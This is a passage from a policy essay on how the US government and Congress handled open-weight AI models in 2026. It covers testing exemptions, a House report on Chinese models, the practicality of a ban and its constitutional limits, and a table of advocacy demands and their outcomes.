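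Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. About 100 security experts wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web accused Anthropic of making the open-weights argument when it suited the company. The charge is only partly fair, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled and had not asked to publish anything.

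The order also helped an open competitor. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%.

### An exemption few developers could read

By late July a crackdown on Chinese open models looked likely. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. SiliconANGLE reports that an earlier plan to list several Chinese laboratories would have "effectively banned" American companies from using their models. That is doubtful, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a free model sends the company nothing. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American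 company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face.

The administration's next step on AI safety exempted open models. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials showed the largest AI companies how it would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, report that the framework covers top American products but not open-weight ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

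The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so most of them could not read the terms of their own exemption. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* and said it was still unclear which models it covered. After what happened to Fable 5, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

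The exemption made some sense while open models were far behind at hacking. It makes less sense now that Britain's AI Security Institute has found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks. It also gives American developers an odd incentive to avoid the tests by releasing their models openly, which they cannot reverse.

### The House chairmen's report

Congress has combined support for American open models with suspicion of Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the House's China and Homeland Security committees, published a joint report on 20 November and want to go further than the bill.

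US lawmakers compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to have it removed. The lawmakers' evidence comes partly from companies that use the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States and uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

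DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months. That model was part of a larger system, so the figure is weak evidence of how long it would take to replace models from the other 24 families. The committees also accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The comparison with Huawei is therefore weaker as an argument about spying than as an argument about dependence.

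*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a "bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would limit who may use the models, but private companies such as Airbnb could mostly keep using them.

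In their most alarming evidence, the chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars, and that a hacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks. Rules for federal contractors might reduce American dependence on China, but they would do nothing about either of these problems.

Business responded on 2 December, when the trade group BSA urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and said that companies across the economy benefit from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its case for letting customers choose between open and closed models had hardly changed since August. The chairmen's report is not binding, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

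### What a ban would need

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The government would first have to define which models the ban covered. A ban on all open weights would include small models that translate menus, so a sensible law would apply only to models that failed a test or exceeded some capability threshold. The government would then have to identify whom it could enforce the law against.

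| Whom the law could bind | What it could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | Pass a test before publishing weights | Foreign models, and everything already published |
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | Remove banned models and their variants | Copies on foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run banned models | Private hardware and foreign clouds |
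| Businesses | Stop using banned models | Criminals |

Removing variants would be hard. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but even slight fine-tuning changes the file. A cloud company would have to inspect what its customers run on rented machines, and many customers rent them because their work is private. Removal would also hurt other countries, whose companies and universities get open models from the same American sites.

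Tech Policy Press published the best argument that a ban could still work. Governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement without expecting perfect obedience, so opponents' objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban does not rule one out. Most people would get a dangerous model from a well-known site or run it on a large American cloud, and US law can reach both. Enforcement is also easier because a model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, which few criminals own. This advantage will shrink as smaller models gain the same abilities.

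The value of an imperfect ban depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If a ban deterred nine in ten of the people who would misuse a model, the added damage in the earlier ransomware example would fall from $20 million a year to $2 million, which is a good result. The same ban would be less reassuring against engineered pandemics, because the one in ten who persist are probably the most determined.

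Khawam says export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The download is a bad place to apply them. An article on Just Security explains that a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. Current American export rules also generally exclude already published information.

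Controls work better on things a government can count or a company can refuse to supply. Chips are physical, and only a few companies make the best ones or the machines that produce them. A closed model's developer can cut off accounts it suspects of distillation. Restricting chips and cutting off these accounts would slow foreign developers before they have a model to publish, but only a domestic law could stop an American developer from publishing one.

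That law would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech, but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court's rulings on film censorship suggest that these might include quick decisions by the licensing body and prompt access to a court for any developer it refuses.

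### Demands and outcomes

| Demand | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LAION, 2023: exempt open-source models from some EU rules | Largely met, except for models with systemic risk |
| Surman, 2023: binding criteria for release, open source included | Not met in the United States; partly met in the EU |
| Mozilla and others, March 2024: no limits without evidence of marginal risk | Met by the NTIA |
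| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, August 2024: rewrite SB 1047 | Partly met, then overtaken by the veto |
| Buterin, 2025: liability for users and others, with a chip lock in reserve | Neither adopted |
| Start-ups, July 2026: keep access to Chinese models | Met so far |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and others, July 2026: no premature restrictions | Met so far |
| Amodei, July 2026: mandatory tests for capable models, open and closed | Not met; American tests are voluntary and exempt open models |

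Supporters of open models have done well, but the table does not show that their letters were the cause. The 2026 signers asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, which the Action Plan had promised a year earlier. They also opposed premature restrictions, and the White House exempted open models eleven days later. But it had already dismissed talk of a ban and was consulting large AI companies in private. AI News points out that the letter had no specific legislative proposal attached, so no one could trace a clause in a law back to it.

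The August amendments to SB 1047 met two of the objections in Mozilla's letter within a week, but Anthropic had asked for similar changes in July, and Wiener credited Anthropic by name. Newsom heard from OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California before he vetoed the bill, and the reason he stressed was not among the four in Mozilla's letter. The NTIA received more than 300 public comments.

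Some ideas reached lawmakers through individual researchers rather than petitions. Rishi Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal-risk method in 2024, was a lead writer of the report that Newsom commissioned from academics after the veto. SB 53 drew on that report.
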